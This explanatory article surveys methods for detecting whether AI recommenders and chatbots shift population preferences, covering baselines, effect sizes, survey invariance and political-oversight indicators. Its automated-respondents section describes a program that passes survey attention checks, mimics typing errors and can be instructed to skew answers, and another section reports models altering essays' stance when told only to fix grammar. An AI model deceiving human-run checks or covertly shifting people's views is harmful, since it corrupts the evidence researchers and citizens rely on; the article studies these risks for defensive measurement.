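# Detecting population-level preference drift caused by AI systems

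## What is preference drift, and why look for it?

Preference drift is a gradual change in what people want, relative to a stated baseline (the state or trend that researchers compare later preferences with). Researchers look for it in populations that use artificial intelligence (AI), especially the algorithms that arrange social media feeds and the chatbots that answer questions. Their interest is partly scientific, since nobody knows how much these systems shape taste, and partly political, since some writers fear that a public could slowly lose the desire to correct the institutions that govern it.

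*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that a system would not typically reach on its own. The paper applies the term to how people think and act, as when someone slowly stops checking political claims before sharing them. Preference drift is the same kind of shift in what people want. The term is neutral, because people may drift towards preferences they would welcome on reflection.

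### Wants, beliefs, moods and behaviour

Someone prefers one thing to another if they want it more. For example, a woman with time for one article at breakfast might prefer reading about the town council to reading about the local football club. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats a preference like hers as a mental state that causes her choice. On an older view, still common in economics, a preference is only a pattern in what people choose, so any lasting switch to football is by definition a change of preference. If preferences are mental states, the same switch can have several causes, only some of which are changes in what she wants.

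A person's choices can change because her beliefs change, even when her wants stay the same. In standard decision theory, the value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a useful council report is worth 10 to the reader, a useless one 0, and the football article always 4. She thinks half the council reports are useful, so reading one is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and she picks the council report. Then she learns that most of the reports repeat press releases, and she lowers her probability that a report is useful to 0.3. Reading one is now worth 3, so she picks the football article, although she values useful council news exactly as much as before. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived change of preference, since it follows from new information.

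If the probability stays at 0.5 but the value of a useful report falls from 10 to 7, the council report is worth 3.5, and she turns to football again. This time the value she places on a useful report has changed, which Strohmaier and Messerli call fundamental preference change. An observer who sees only what she reads cannot tell the two cases apart. Preference drift in the strict sense is the second case, where the value falls slowly from 10 to 7.

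A change in mood is easier to recognise because it passes. After a bad night, the reader picks the light football article, but the next morning she goes back to reading about the council. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. Hunger and arousal change the momentary layer within hours, but the political worry is about the layers that change more slowly.

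Behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same. A reader who prefers council reports to football may read more football because the newspaper puts its council reports behind a paywall, or because an algorithm lists football at the top of the page and she reads whatever comes first. If she were offered both articles side by side on equal terms, she would still choose the council report.

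In practice these changes happen together. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the content shown to users affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. One change can also lead to another. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A reader who chooses the football article for two years because it is listed first may end up preferring it.

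### What changes in a population

At the population level, preference drift is a change in the distribution of people's wants. Suppose every adult in a town rates their interest in council news from 0 to 10. The average might fall from 6 to 5, and most studies are designed to detect this kind of change.

The average might also stay at 6 while the spread changes. The town could become more uniform, with nearly everyone close to 6, or it could split, with half the residents at 9 and half at 3. Both possibilities appear in theoretical work on AI. In a computer simulation by Carroll and colleagues, an algorithm that aimed at long-run engagement drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single spot. *Polarization by Design* (2025), a mathematical model of political elites who can pay to shape opinion, predicts that opinion polarises faster when persuasion is cheaper. Neither result comes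 from observing real people, but together they show why a study that reports only averages could miss a large change.

A population's preferences can also change when no individual's do. If older residents rate council news at 8 and younger ones at 4, the average falls as older residents die and younger ones come of age. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early-life conditions shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. Migration can have the same effect.

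### Recommenders, chatbots and two kinds of exposure

A recommender is an algorithm that selects and orders the content a user sees. The user picks something from a list, and earlier lists and choices help determine the next one. Most large social media and video sites use recommenders. A chatbot is a program that composes replies in ordinary language. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues contrast it with earlier information technology, which mainly retrieves, filters and ranks existing material. A chatbot produces text for one user, can draw on past conversations, and tends to agree with that user. A recommender affects which article the breakfast reader sees first. A chatbot might summarise the council meeting for her, or answer when she asks whether it is worth her time.

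Both have very large audiences. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp between July and September 2026. That figure overstates the audience of Meta's recommenders, since many people use Messenger and WhatsApp only for private messages. It also excludes YouTube and TikTok.

The best recent figures on chatbot use come from the US. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT was used by 44%, up from 34% a year earlier, and was much more common among adults under 50 (57%) than among those aged 50 and over (28%). Only 13% of adults got news from a chatbot, so most use was not overtly political.

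The other half of the country can't serve as a comparison group without AI, because that half is exposed to AI too. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a distinction from air pollution research, between the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air and the amount that any one resident breathes in. Personal exposure to AI is a person's own direct use of a system. Ambient exposure is contact with AI through other people, institutions and shared media, and it reaches users and non-users alike. The breakfast reader may have no social media account, but her newspaper's editor may still choose stories that do well in social media feeds, and her neighbours talk about what their feeds showed them.

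Six in ten adults in the Pew survey said they read the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results, which is more than the share who use chatbots. Some people who report no chatbot use therefore still read AI-written text.

Social media feeds partly fit both categories. Parikh and colleagues count algorithmic curation as ambient because the user does not choose the algorithm, but they concede that scrolling through a curated feed is also a personal choice. For measurement, it is more practical to count a person's own scrolling as personal exposure, since a researcher can ask or pay that person to stop. Influence that reaches the person through other people's scrolling is ambient, and no individual can opt out of it.

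### The political worry

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover by machines. They say economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people openly steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need human labour and thought, which limits how far they can neglect the people who provide it. AI that replaces human work removes that limit. Much of this argument would hold even if nobody's preferences changed, because citizens might demand reform as much as ever but lack the leverage to get it.

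Culture both reflects and shapes what people want, and public opinion influences who wins elections. If AI systems come to write, select and discuss a growing share of what people read and watch, they will influence what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the whole process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

Suppose the council in the breakfast reader's town wastes a large sum on a failed building project. Residents would ordinarily read about it, grow angry and vote the councillors out. But if most residents have lost interest in the council over the past ten years, the councillors face little pressure to correct the mistake. This can happen even though nobody has closed the newspaper or threatened a voter, and residents still read what they like and vote as they wish.

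Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls such a loss "self-concealing". People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but a preference that has drifted feels like any other. Sahoo infers that boycotts, public consultations and elections are not enough to protect against drift, because they all depend on people recognising that something is wrong. This inference is plausible, but Sahoo cites only one work, from 2014, for the further claim that recommenders have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

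Other versions of the worry involve different actors or different harms. *Polarization by Design* describes deliberate shaping, in which elites can partly choose the public preferences that once constrained them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises the possibility that citizens who let chatbots form their opinions will have less coherent preferences, which would be a loss even if the average opinion stayed the same.

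If drift does keep the people it affects from noticing it, we will learn little by asking them whether AI has changed them. Comparing groups or dates does not depend on anyone noticing a change in themselves, which is the main reason to look for drift with the methods of social science.

### Reasons for doubt

New technologies have long changed people's tastes. Kanwal and Tran collect arguments and evidence that tools and media, including television and smartphones, change what people pay attention to and so, plausibly, what they seek. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately, often with wide approval. Seen this way, a change in what people want after the arrival of AI would continue a long history and would not in itself be cause for alarm.

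Kulveit and colleagues grant that technologies such as the printing press had enormous effects on culture. But they argue that people remained indispensable for producing culture and passing it on, whereas AI could eventually replace them in every such role. This is a forecast about future systems, and it provides little evidence about whether present ones have changed what people want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such forecasts also assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

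The other reason for doubt is that persuasion is hard. Even *Polarization by Design* assumes that public preferences are sticky and costly to change, and describes the historical tools for changing them as blunt and slow. Recent evidence has weakened this objection but not removed it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading chatbot models persuaded people more effectively than real campaign advertisements, whereas earlier work in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But persuading people on a political issue is not enough to show preference drift. An argument can win someone over by changing a belief rather than a preference, as the news about press releases did for the breakfast reader, and the effect may fade.

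Both camps can agree that people's preferences change, but they disagree about how much of the change AI causes. Answering that question requires comparing how preferences change with AI to how they would have changed without it.

### Four tools for making the comparison

Ideally, a researcher would compare what people want with what the same people would want, on the same date, if they had not encountered the AI system. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so every method for detecting drift substitutes a baseline for it, and the choice of baseline is open to argument.

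Comparing people who use a recommender with people who don't is a poor way to measure its effect on preferences, because the two groups may have differed before any exposure. For example, residents who care little for the council may be more likely to take up social media. Random assignment addresses this problem. A researcher could recruit 2,000 residents and randomly assign each one to use the feed or stay off it for the next few months. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, temperament, politics and everything else, including traits no one has measured. Any later difference in their average preferences, beyond what chance would produce, is then an effect of the assignment. This difference reflects only the effect of personal exposure, and does so imperfectly if the groups influence each other.

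Suppose that after those months the group with the feed rates its interest in council news at 5.8 on average and the group without it at 6.0. Whether a gap of 0.2 points is large depends on how much people differ to begin with. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the typical spread of answers in the population:

effect in SD = (average with exposure − average without exposure) ÷ SD

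If the SD is 2 points, the effect is −0.1 SD. Expressing effects in SDs lets us compare studies that use different scales. An effect of −0.1 SD is hardly noticeable in one person. If answers follow a bell curve, it moves someone from the middle of the population down to about the 46th percentile. It can matter more across an electorate. If 52% of voters favour a measure, a shift of 0.1 SD against it in everyone's underlying attitude leaves about 48% in favour.

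Chance also affects any result, because another 2,000 residents would have given slightly different answers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would include the true effect if the study were repeated many times. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval around −0.1 SD runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 200 in each group, the interval around the same estimate would run from about −0.30 to +0.10. Researchers often report such a result as "no effect", although it is compatible with a fall three times as large as the estimate.

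## What should changed preferences be compared with?

Suppose a survey in the breakfast reader's town asks whether an outside auditor should check the council's accounts every year. Before AI systems arrived, 50% of residents were in favour. Three years later, support is 56% among users of a recommender called A, 57% among users of a rival called B, and 54% among people who use no AI system. Support had been growing by one percentage point a year before the systems arrived, so extending that trend would give 53% by now. How far A's users have drifted depends on which of the other figures we subtract from 56.

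| Baseline | Support | Drift among A's users | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people earlier | 50% | +6 points | All change since then, whatever its cause |
| Unexposed people now | 54% | +2 points | What personal use of A adds, if the groups began alike |
| Users of system B now | 57% | −1 point | What A does compared with B, if their users began alike |
| Forecast of the earlier trend | 53% | +3 points | Departure from the course support was already on |

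### What each baseline leaves out

The six-point rise includes everything that happened in those three years. If the treasurer stole from the council in the meantime, part of the rise is a response to the theft. (If the survey questioned new people each time, the figure would also move as new generations replaced old ones.)

Residents who use no AI lived through the theft too, so comparing A's users with them removes its effect if it moved both groups equally. But the groups may have started at different levels of support. Suppose A's future users began at 52% and the non-users at 48%. Then A's users rose by 4 points and the non-users by 6, so the apparent drift of +2 points becomes −2 once the starting levels are taken into account. The comparison also misses ambient exposure. If AI-written news raised support by 3 points across the whole town, the subtraction cancels that rise.

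Comparing two systems is useful for choosing between them. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a trial at the online furniture shop Wayfair, where 95% of customers saw the shop's usual recommender and 5% saw recommendations based on popularity. It reports that the usual recommender led people to search and click more. The trial doesn't show how people would shop with no recommendations. Similarly, in the town, support for the audit is a point lower among A's users than among B's, but both groups support it more than unexposed people do.

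A forecast needs no comparison group, so it can detect an effect that reaches everyone. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses this method to study changes that Facebook made to its feed. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the pattern of political posts before each change, projected that pattern forward, and compared the projection with what users saw over the next one to four years. Political posts' share of the feed differed from the forecast immediately and continued to differ, while their absolute number changed by less than 1%. The study measured what people saw rather than what they wanted, but preferences can be forecast in the same way. The weakness in both cases is the assumption that nothing else would have changed the trend.

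### Natural preference shifts

A trend line treats the town as a single number. Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed forecasting each user's preferences separately and asking how they would have developed without a recommender. Because data on users without a recommender are scarce, they approximated that condition with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the changes users would undergo with it "natural preference shifts". *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) dealt with the same lack of data by building a mathematical model of people who search for items unaided.

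Nobody observes preferences directly, so the method infers them from clicks. It assumes a rule that links the two:

probability of choosing an item ∝ (its share of the list) × e^(β × its value to the user)

Here β measures how consistently the user's choices follow her values. If β is 1 and the breakfast reader values a council report one unit more than a football article, she picks the report about 73% of the time from a list of just those two. Conversely, a rate of 73% implies a gap of one unit, and a later rate of 50% implies that the gap has closed. A neural network learns from past lists and choices to estimate each user's preferences at every step. It is trained to make estimates that predict the user's next choice.

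The result depends heavily on the rule assumed to link preferences to clicks. If a reader clicks whatever comes first and the rule ignores position, reordering the page will look like a change in what she wants. Carroll and colleagues tested the method with a partly wrong rule and found that the estimates were still good, though real users could depart from the rule in many other ways.

To produce the baseline, the researchers give the network a random list and let it draw a likely choice. They add that choice to the user's history, update the estimated preferences and repeat. They then do the same with the recommender they want to judge, and measure the distance between the two paths:

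distance = sum over all steps of the average of (value of the chosen item under the preferences formed with the recommender − value of the same item under natural preferences)

If the reader chooses a football article that she values at 8 but would have valued at 3 after random lists, that step adds 5 to the distance. The formula covers only the items she chooses, which is a serious gap when the worry about drift is political. She could lose all interest in the council without adding to the distance, as long as she valued the football articles equally on both paths.

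In the simulation mentioned earlier, the recommender that aimed at long-run engagement achieved a total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. But measured by the users' natural preferences, the chosen items were worth −1.09 and 2.01 respectively, so the distances between engagement and this value were 8.58 and 3.70. When the researchers penalised the long-run recommender for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, its distance fell to 0.71 and its engagement to 5.28.

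The data consisted of 10,000 sequences of ten choices each, all made by simulated users. Carroll and colleagues used a rule from an economic model to determine how preferences changed, and deliberately chose a setting in which the long-run recommender would gain by shifting users' preferences. The tests show only that the method can recover preferences when the researcher already knows the true ones.

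Much of the later work still uses models and simulations. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a mathematical analysis, points out that feedback loops can arise even if preferences never change. An algorithm that learns that a user likes one item shows it more often, and so collects more data about it. *SimUSER* (2025) replaced hand-written simulated users with 50 agents run by a language model and offered them only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the agents tended to rate those genres higher, but the paper calls for further validation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested altered social media feeds on real people, surveying participants three times and recording the 196 million items they saw over six months. It compares ranking systems on outcomes such as polarisation and news knowledge. This avoids inferring preferences from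 clicks, but it doesn't show what would happen without a recommender.

### Is any baseline neutral?

A random feed influences its users too, if only by showing them things they would never have looked for. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made the general problem precise. They represent what a person wants at a given moment by a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. A system influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the paths that the person's reward function might take, compared with a policy of inaction:

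P(path | system) ≠ P(path | inaction)

The definition works only if we can say what inaction is, and the paper concedes that this is difficult in practice. A social media company has to show posts in some order, and closing the platform would affect its users too. The natural course of someone's preferences may also be a poor one. A therapy chatbot is meant to change that course, so a large distance from it might be a sign of success. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline has a worse defect, because it treats every later change of mind as a problem. Kanwal and Tran conclude more broadly that systems that structure interaction are never neutral.

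The chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, is the usual candidate for a neutral baseline, but it favours accounts that post often. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's chronological and engagement-based timelines. News outlets dominated the chronological one far more, probably because they post often.

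In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich raise the deeper objection that an algorithm affects which accounts people follow, and therefore what the chronological feed shows them. They simulated 100 users with interchangeable interests and an algorithm that unfairly boosted some of them. In each round, users had a 5% chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared how often the favoured accounts appeared in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. When the boost had been constant throughout, the two feeds showed these accounts equally often, so the measured bias was zero. When the algorithm had been fair for the first 50 rounds, a large boost introduced afterwards made them appear about four times as often in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one.

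Something similar seems to happen on X (formerly Twitter). In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made political attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect, in line with the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the asymmetry may partly reflect differences between the two groups. But a researcher who had only switched the algorithm off would have found no effect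 on these attitudes.

A comparison can still be useful without being neutral. A regulator deciding whether to make platforms offer a chronological feed needs to know what would happen if people switched to it, whether or not that feed is neutral. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani suggest replacing the word "amplification" with a statement that a post had some percentage greater reach in one system than it would have had in another. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) had made this kind of comparison between users of the ranked timeline and a control group that Twitter kept on a chronological one. In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), the same three writers advise researchers to state their baseline and the period the result covers, and preferably to use several baselines.

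Other declared baselines start from what users accept. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes that auditors compare a platform's feed with one the user has agreed to see. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that a significant change in preferences is not always manipulation, and suggests asking people what kinds of influence they want.

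The reply works for choosing between available systems. It is less helpful for determining whether AI has already changed what a population wants, because no available system recreates the follow lists, newspapers and conversations of a town without AI. If recommenders A and B had both reduced residents' interest in the council by the same amount, comparing them would show no drift, even if the researchers openly declared the baseline. The earlier trend and the unexposed group are more relevant to that question, despite their faults, and a finding that holds under both comparisons deserves more confidence than one that relies on only one of them.

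### How much change counts?

Whatever the baseline, researchers need to decide before seeing the data how large a difference would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, nearly always for results that were not statistically significant. An equivalence test is stricter because it requires the data to rule out effects as large as the smallest one that would matter. If that is 0.1 SD in either direction, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −0.1 and +0.1 SD.

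Suppose the estimated drift is −0.02 SD. With 1,000 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.05, so the researcher can rule out any drift large enough to matter. With 200 in each group, it runs from −0.18 to +0.14, so the researcher can't. A very large study can also find an effect that is real but too small to matter. With 10,000 people in each group, an estimate of 0.04 SD is clearly above zero and below the threshold.

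Narrow limits require many participants. If the true effect is zero, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing the test at the 5% level is approximately

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ (limit in SD)²

This gives 1,713 people per group for a limit of 0.1 SD, and about 6,850 for 0.05 SD.

In medicine, patients can help set the limit. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where patients say they feel slightly better after a drop of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Attitudes have no such marker. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which tested for change across 43 countries, found no substantive basis for a limit and used 0.1 SD. Votes could supply a limit for political preferences. A shift of 0.05 SD would erase the 52% majority mentioned earlier, so a study that can only rule out effects above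 0.1 SD may miss a change that decides a referendum.

Another safeguard is to include outcomes that AI should not affect, such as how many siblings respondents grew up with. If users and non-users of A differ on that, the groups were different before anyone used the app, and earlier differences may also explain a gap in their support for the audit. Facts that predate the exposure work best because ambient exposure could affect almost any current attitude. Finding no difference on these facts does not prove that the groups are alike.

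Chance produces false alarms even when the groups are alike. At the 5% significance level, a test of an unchanged attitude will give a false alarm one time in 20. A researcher who tracks 100 stable attitudes should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here means requiring 0.05% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes small changes harder to detect. With 1,000 people per group, an estimate must reach about 0.16 SD rather than 0.09 SD. Gauthier and colleagues instead combined their questions on policy and current events into a single index. This requires only one test, but opposite movements within the index can cancel out.

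Using more baselines also increases the expected number of false alarms. Checking 100 stable attitudes against all four baselines takes 400 tests, which would produce about 20 false alarms at the 5% significance level. A researcher who picks the baseline after seeing the results will therefore nearly always have some drift to report.

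## Can surveys, behaviour and text measure what people want?

Every figure for the audit in the breakfast reader's town came from asking residents a question. Economists call such an answer a stated preference. Researchers infer revealed preferences from people's choices, an approach that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces to Samuelson's 1938 work. They can also look for opinions in writing such as letters, complaints and posts. All three kinds of evidence can change while what people want stays the same.

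### Answers, choices and texts

People don't have to give anything up to tell a survey that they want something. If the treasurer's theft makes it embarrassing to defend the council, more residents will tell an interviewer that they support the audit, even if nobody wants it more than before.

Platforms rely mainly on behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that recommenders have largely dropped users' ratings because ratings are worse at predicting what users do. But clicking takes almost no effort, and people click on things they would rather not see. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered preferences, the choices people would make if they had adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For example, many users deplore the anger in online debate but still engage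 with posts that provoke it.

Spending money is stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a month of the local newspaper is worth to the breakfast reader. She names the most she would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the paper at that price, and otherwise she buys nothing. This rule gives her a reason to be honest. If the paper is worth $6 to her and she names $9, she may have to pay $8 for it. If she names $4, she may miss the chance to buy it for $5.

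Her figure could still fall to $3 without any loss of interest in the council. She may have lost her job, or a chatbot may now give her the same news for free. The researcher can check for a drop in income by offering a cinema ticket in the same way, since lower income should reduce both figures. The chatbot explanation is harder to rule out.

Texts come only from people who bother to write. Letters to a local newspaper can become more critical of the council because different residents have started writing in, or because the same residents have started using software that changes what they write.

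### Does the question still mean the same thing?

A survey question has measurement invariance if people with the same wants tend to give the same answers, whatever group they belong to and whenever they answer. A common statistical model makes this precise:

answer = a + b × want + random error

Here b is how strongly answers respond to the want, and a is the average answer of someone whose want is zero. Researchers can compare averages from two years only if a and b are the same in both. If a rises by 0.5 and nobody's wants change, the average answer still rises by 0.5.

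AI could change what people take a survey question to mean. When the town's first survey asked about "an outside auditor", residents may have pictured an accountant. Three years later, many may picture a computer program. If they distrust the program, support for an outside auditor will fall, even though they want someone to check the accounts as much as before.

Researchers can detect a change in a survey question's meaning by using anchor items, which are questions whose meaning is unlikely to have changed. For a question about auditing a council, the anchors might be whether the council should publish its invoices, whether residents should be able to read its contracts, and whether councillors who break spending rules should lose their seats. The researcher compares residents who gave the same answers to the anchors in different years. Suppose that among those who said yes to two of the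 three, 60% supported the audit in the first survey but only 45% do now. Their general wish for scrutiny seems unchanged, so the audit question has probably changed meaning. They might instead have turned against auditors in particular, which the researcher can check by asking what they pictured when they answered. The test will miss the change if all four questions have changed meaning together.

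Repeating the exact wording in the same place in the questionnaire removes one source of false change, but what "auditor" brings to mind can still change between surveys. A researcher who foresees this can give a random half of each sample a second wording, such as "an accountant from outside the town". If the two versions get equal support in the first survey but differ by ten points in the third, the meaning of the original wording has shifted.

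Rating scales can also shift in a way that hides drift. If the whole town loses interest in the council, a woman who reads one council report a month may still rate her interest at 6 out of 10, because she follows the council more closely than her neighbours. To detect this, researchers can describe a fictional resident who reads one report a month and ask people to rate her interest too. Suppose her average rating rises from 4 to 6 while residents' average rating of themselves stays at 6. On average, residents used to rate themselves above her and now rate themselves level with her, so their interest has probably fallen.

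### Automated respondents

Many surveys recruit volunteers online and pay them a small fee. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes such surveys on its own. The program gave each imaginary respondent an age, income and political party, kept track of earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. When Westwood added an instruction to favour the Republicans, approval of President Trump among the imaginary respondents rose from 34% to 98%, while the parties they claimed to support barely changed.

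A small number of bots can distort a survey. Suppose true support for the audit stays at 50%, but 5% of responses now come from bots that answer yes 80% of the time:

measured support = 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 80% = 51.5%

If the bots arrived between two surveys, the town appears to have drifted by 1.5 points. If they had made up 5% of both samples, most of the error would cancel out. A larger sample makes this false drift more convincing. With 1,000 responses in each survey, chance alone often produces a gap of 1.5 points, but with 10,000 it rarely produces a gap above 1.4.

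Bots can also distort randomised experiments. Westwood found that the program could often guess a study's hypothesis and give answers that confirmed it, whereas bots that ignored the treatment would only shrink the measured effect.

Researchers disagree about whether such programs are common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is far easier than maintaining a false identity on a platform that checks accounts and devices over time. One of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test Prolific's detection tool.

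The best estimates come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail, then kept the five that worked best. Of these people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, though some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text. A program designed with full knowledge of the tests evaded detection, but using it to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. That would deter someone who wanted the fee, but not a government or campaign that wanted to change a poll's results.

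The suspect responses also changed a result. Mechanical Turk respondents rated the use of AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people surveyed in person did (2.33 against 0.86). After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, the ratings were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who compared the raw figures with an older survey of humans might have concluded that social norms had changed.

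Removing suspect respondents can also bias a survey. People who use AI to answer surveys may sincerely think the practice is ethical, so excluding them could make the public look more disapproving of it than it is. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening 11,114 online volunteers. One of them, matching volunteers to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

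AI-assisted survey answers are easier to detect from how people enter them than from the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test checked for unnatural typing and pasting. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for spotting AI-written text did little better than chance against programs that imitated a whole respondent. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), asking people not to use AI had only a limited effect. Recruiting through random postal addresses gives stronger protection because fraudsters can't easily get invited, and Westwood thinks such surveys are probably immune. To track drift, researchers should recruit in the same way every time and report results both with and without the flagged responses.

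### Opinions drafted by AI

When a chatbot helps someone write, the text can misrepresent their views even if identity checks confirm that they are a real person. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the chatbot than among those without access. However, the heavy users chose how much help to take, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

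A second test, by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids that problem by comparing how students and three AI models revised the same 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models moved the essays further than the students did, and in a common direction, towards support for the cars. Where one student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, a model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. If residents used AI to polish their letters to the newspaper, the published letters could converge on a new opinion that few of the residents held.

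AI-drafted text is already common in records of public opinion. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 consumer complaints and estimated that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text of financial complaints by late 2024. AI-drafted text also appears in Change.org petitions and Reddit posts. AI may also affect what people write unaided. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that spoken language has changed since ChatGPT appeared.

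AI also affects how many people write. A simple model treats a complaint as worthwhile if

chance of success × value of the correction > cost of complaining

Suppose the breakfast reader would value the recovery of some wasted council money at $100, and thinks a complaint has a 20% chance of achieving it. Complaining is then worth $20 to her. If writing the letter takes an evening that she values at $40, she won't write it. If a chatbot cuts that cost to $5, she would complain even if she now cared half as much, because the complaint would still be worth $10 to her. Complaints can therefore become more common even when people care less about getting problems corrected.

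Complaints have risen sharply. Syzov (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, reports that complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman grew from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. The article describes work by the researcher Chris Schmitz, who examined 84 possible cases of such increases in 11 jurisdictions but does not claim that AI caused them. Other causes are plausible. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributes a rise in UK property complaints to AI, new housing law and greater awareness of rights.

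### Measuring the demand for political correction

Researchers could track several signs of how much people want to correct the institutions that govern them, though no single number measures it. A fall in any of these signs could have at least two harmless or partly harmless explanations. People may be content, or they may want change as much as ever but have given up on getting it.

| Indicator | What to record | Why contented people do less | Why resigned people do less |
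|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Share of eligible adults who vote | Any likely winner is acceptable | No winner would change anything |
| Protest | Participants per 1,000 adults | They have no grievance | Earlier protests achieved nothing |
| Petitioning | Verified signers, each counted once | They like current policy | Officials ignore petitions |
| Complaints | Number of people who complain, and how they wrote the complaint | Services work well | Earlier complaints went unanswered |
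| Willingness to pay for independent news | Highest price named in the random-price test | Little seems to need watching | Knowing more would not help |
| Support for oversight | Agreement with a fixed set of questions, including anchors | The council seems honest | Audits never lead to action |

Counts of public comments can be wrong even without AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a US government website that let anyone submitting a comment claim to represent up to 999,999 people. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on one proposed rule, but the true number was just over 164,000.

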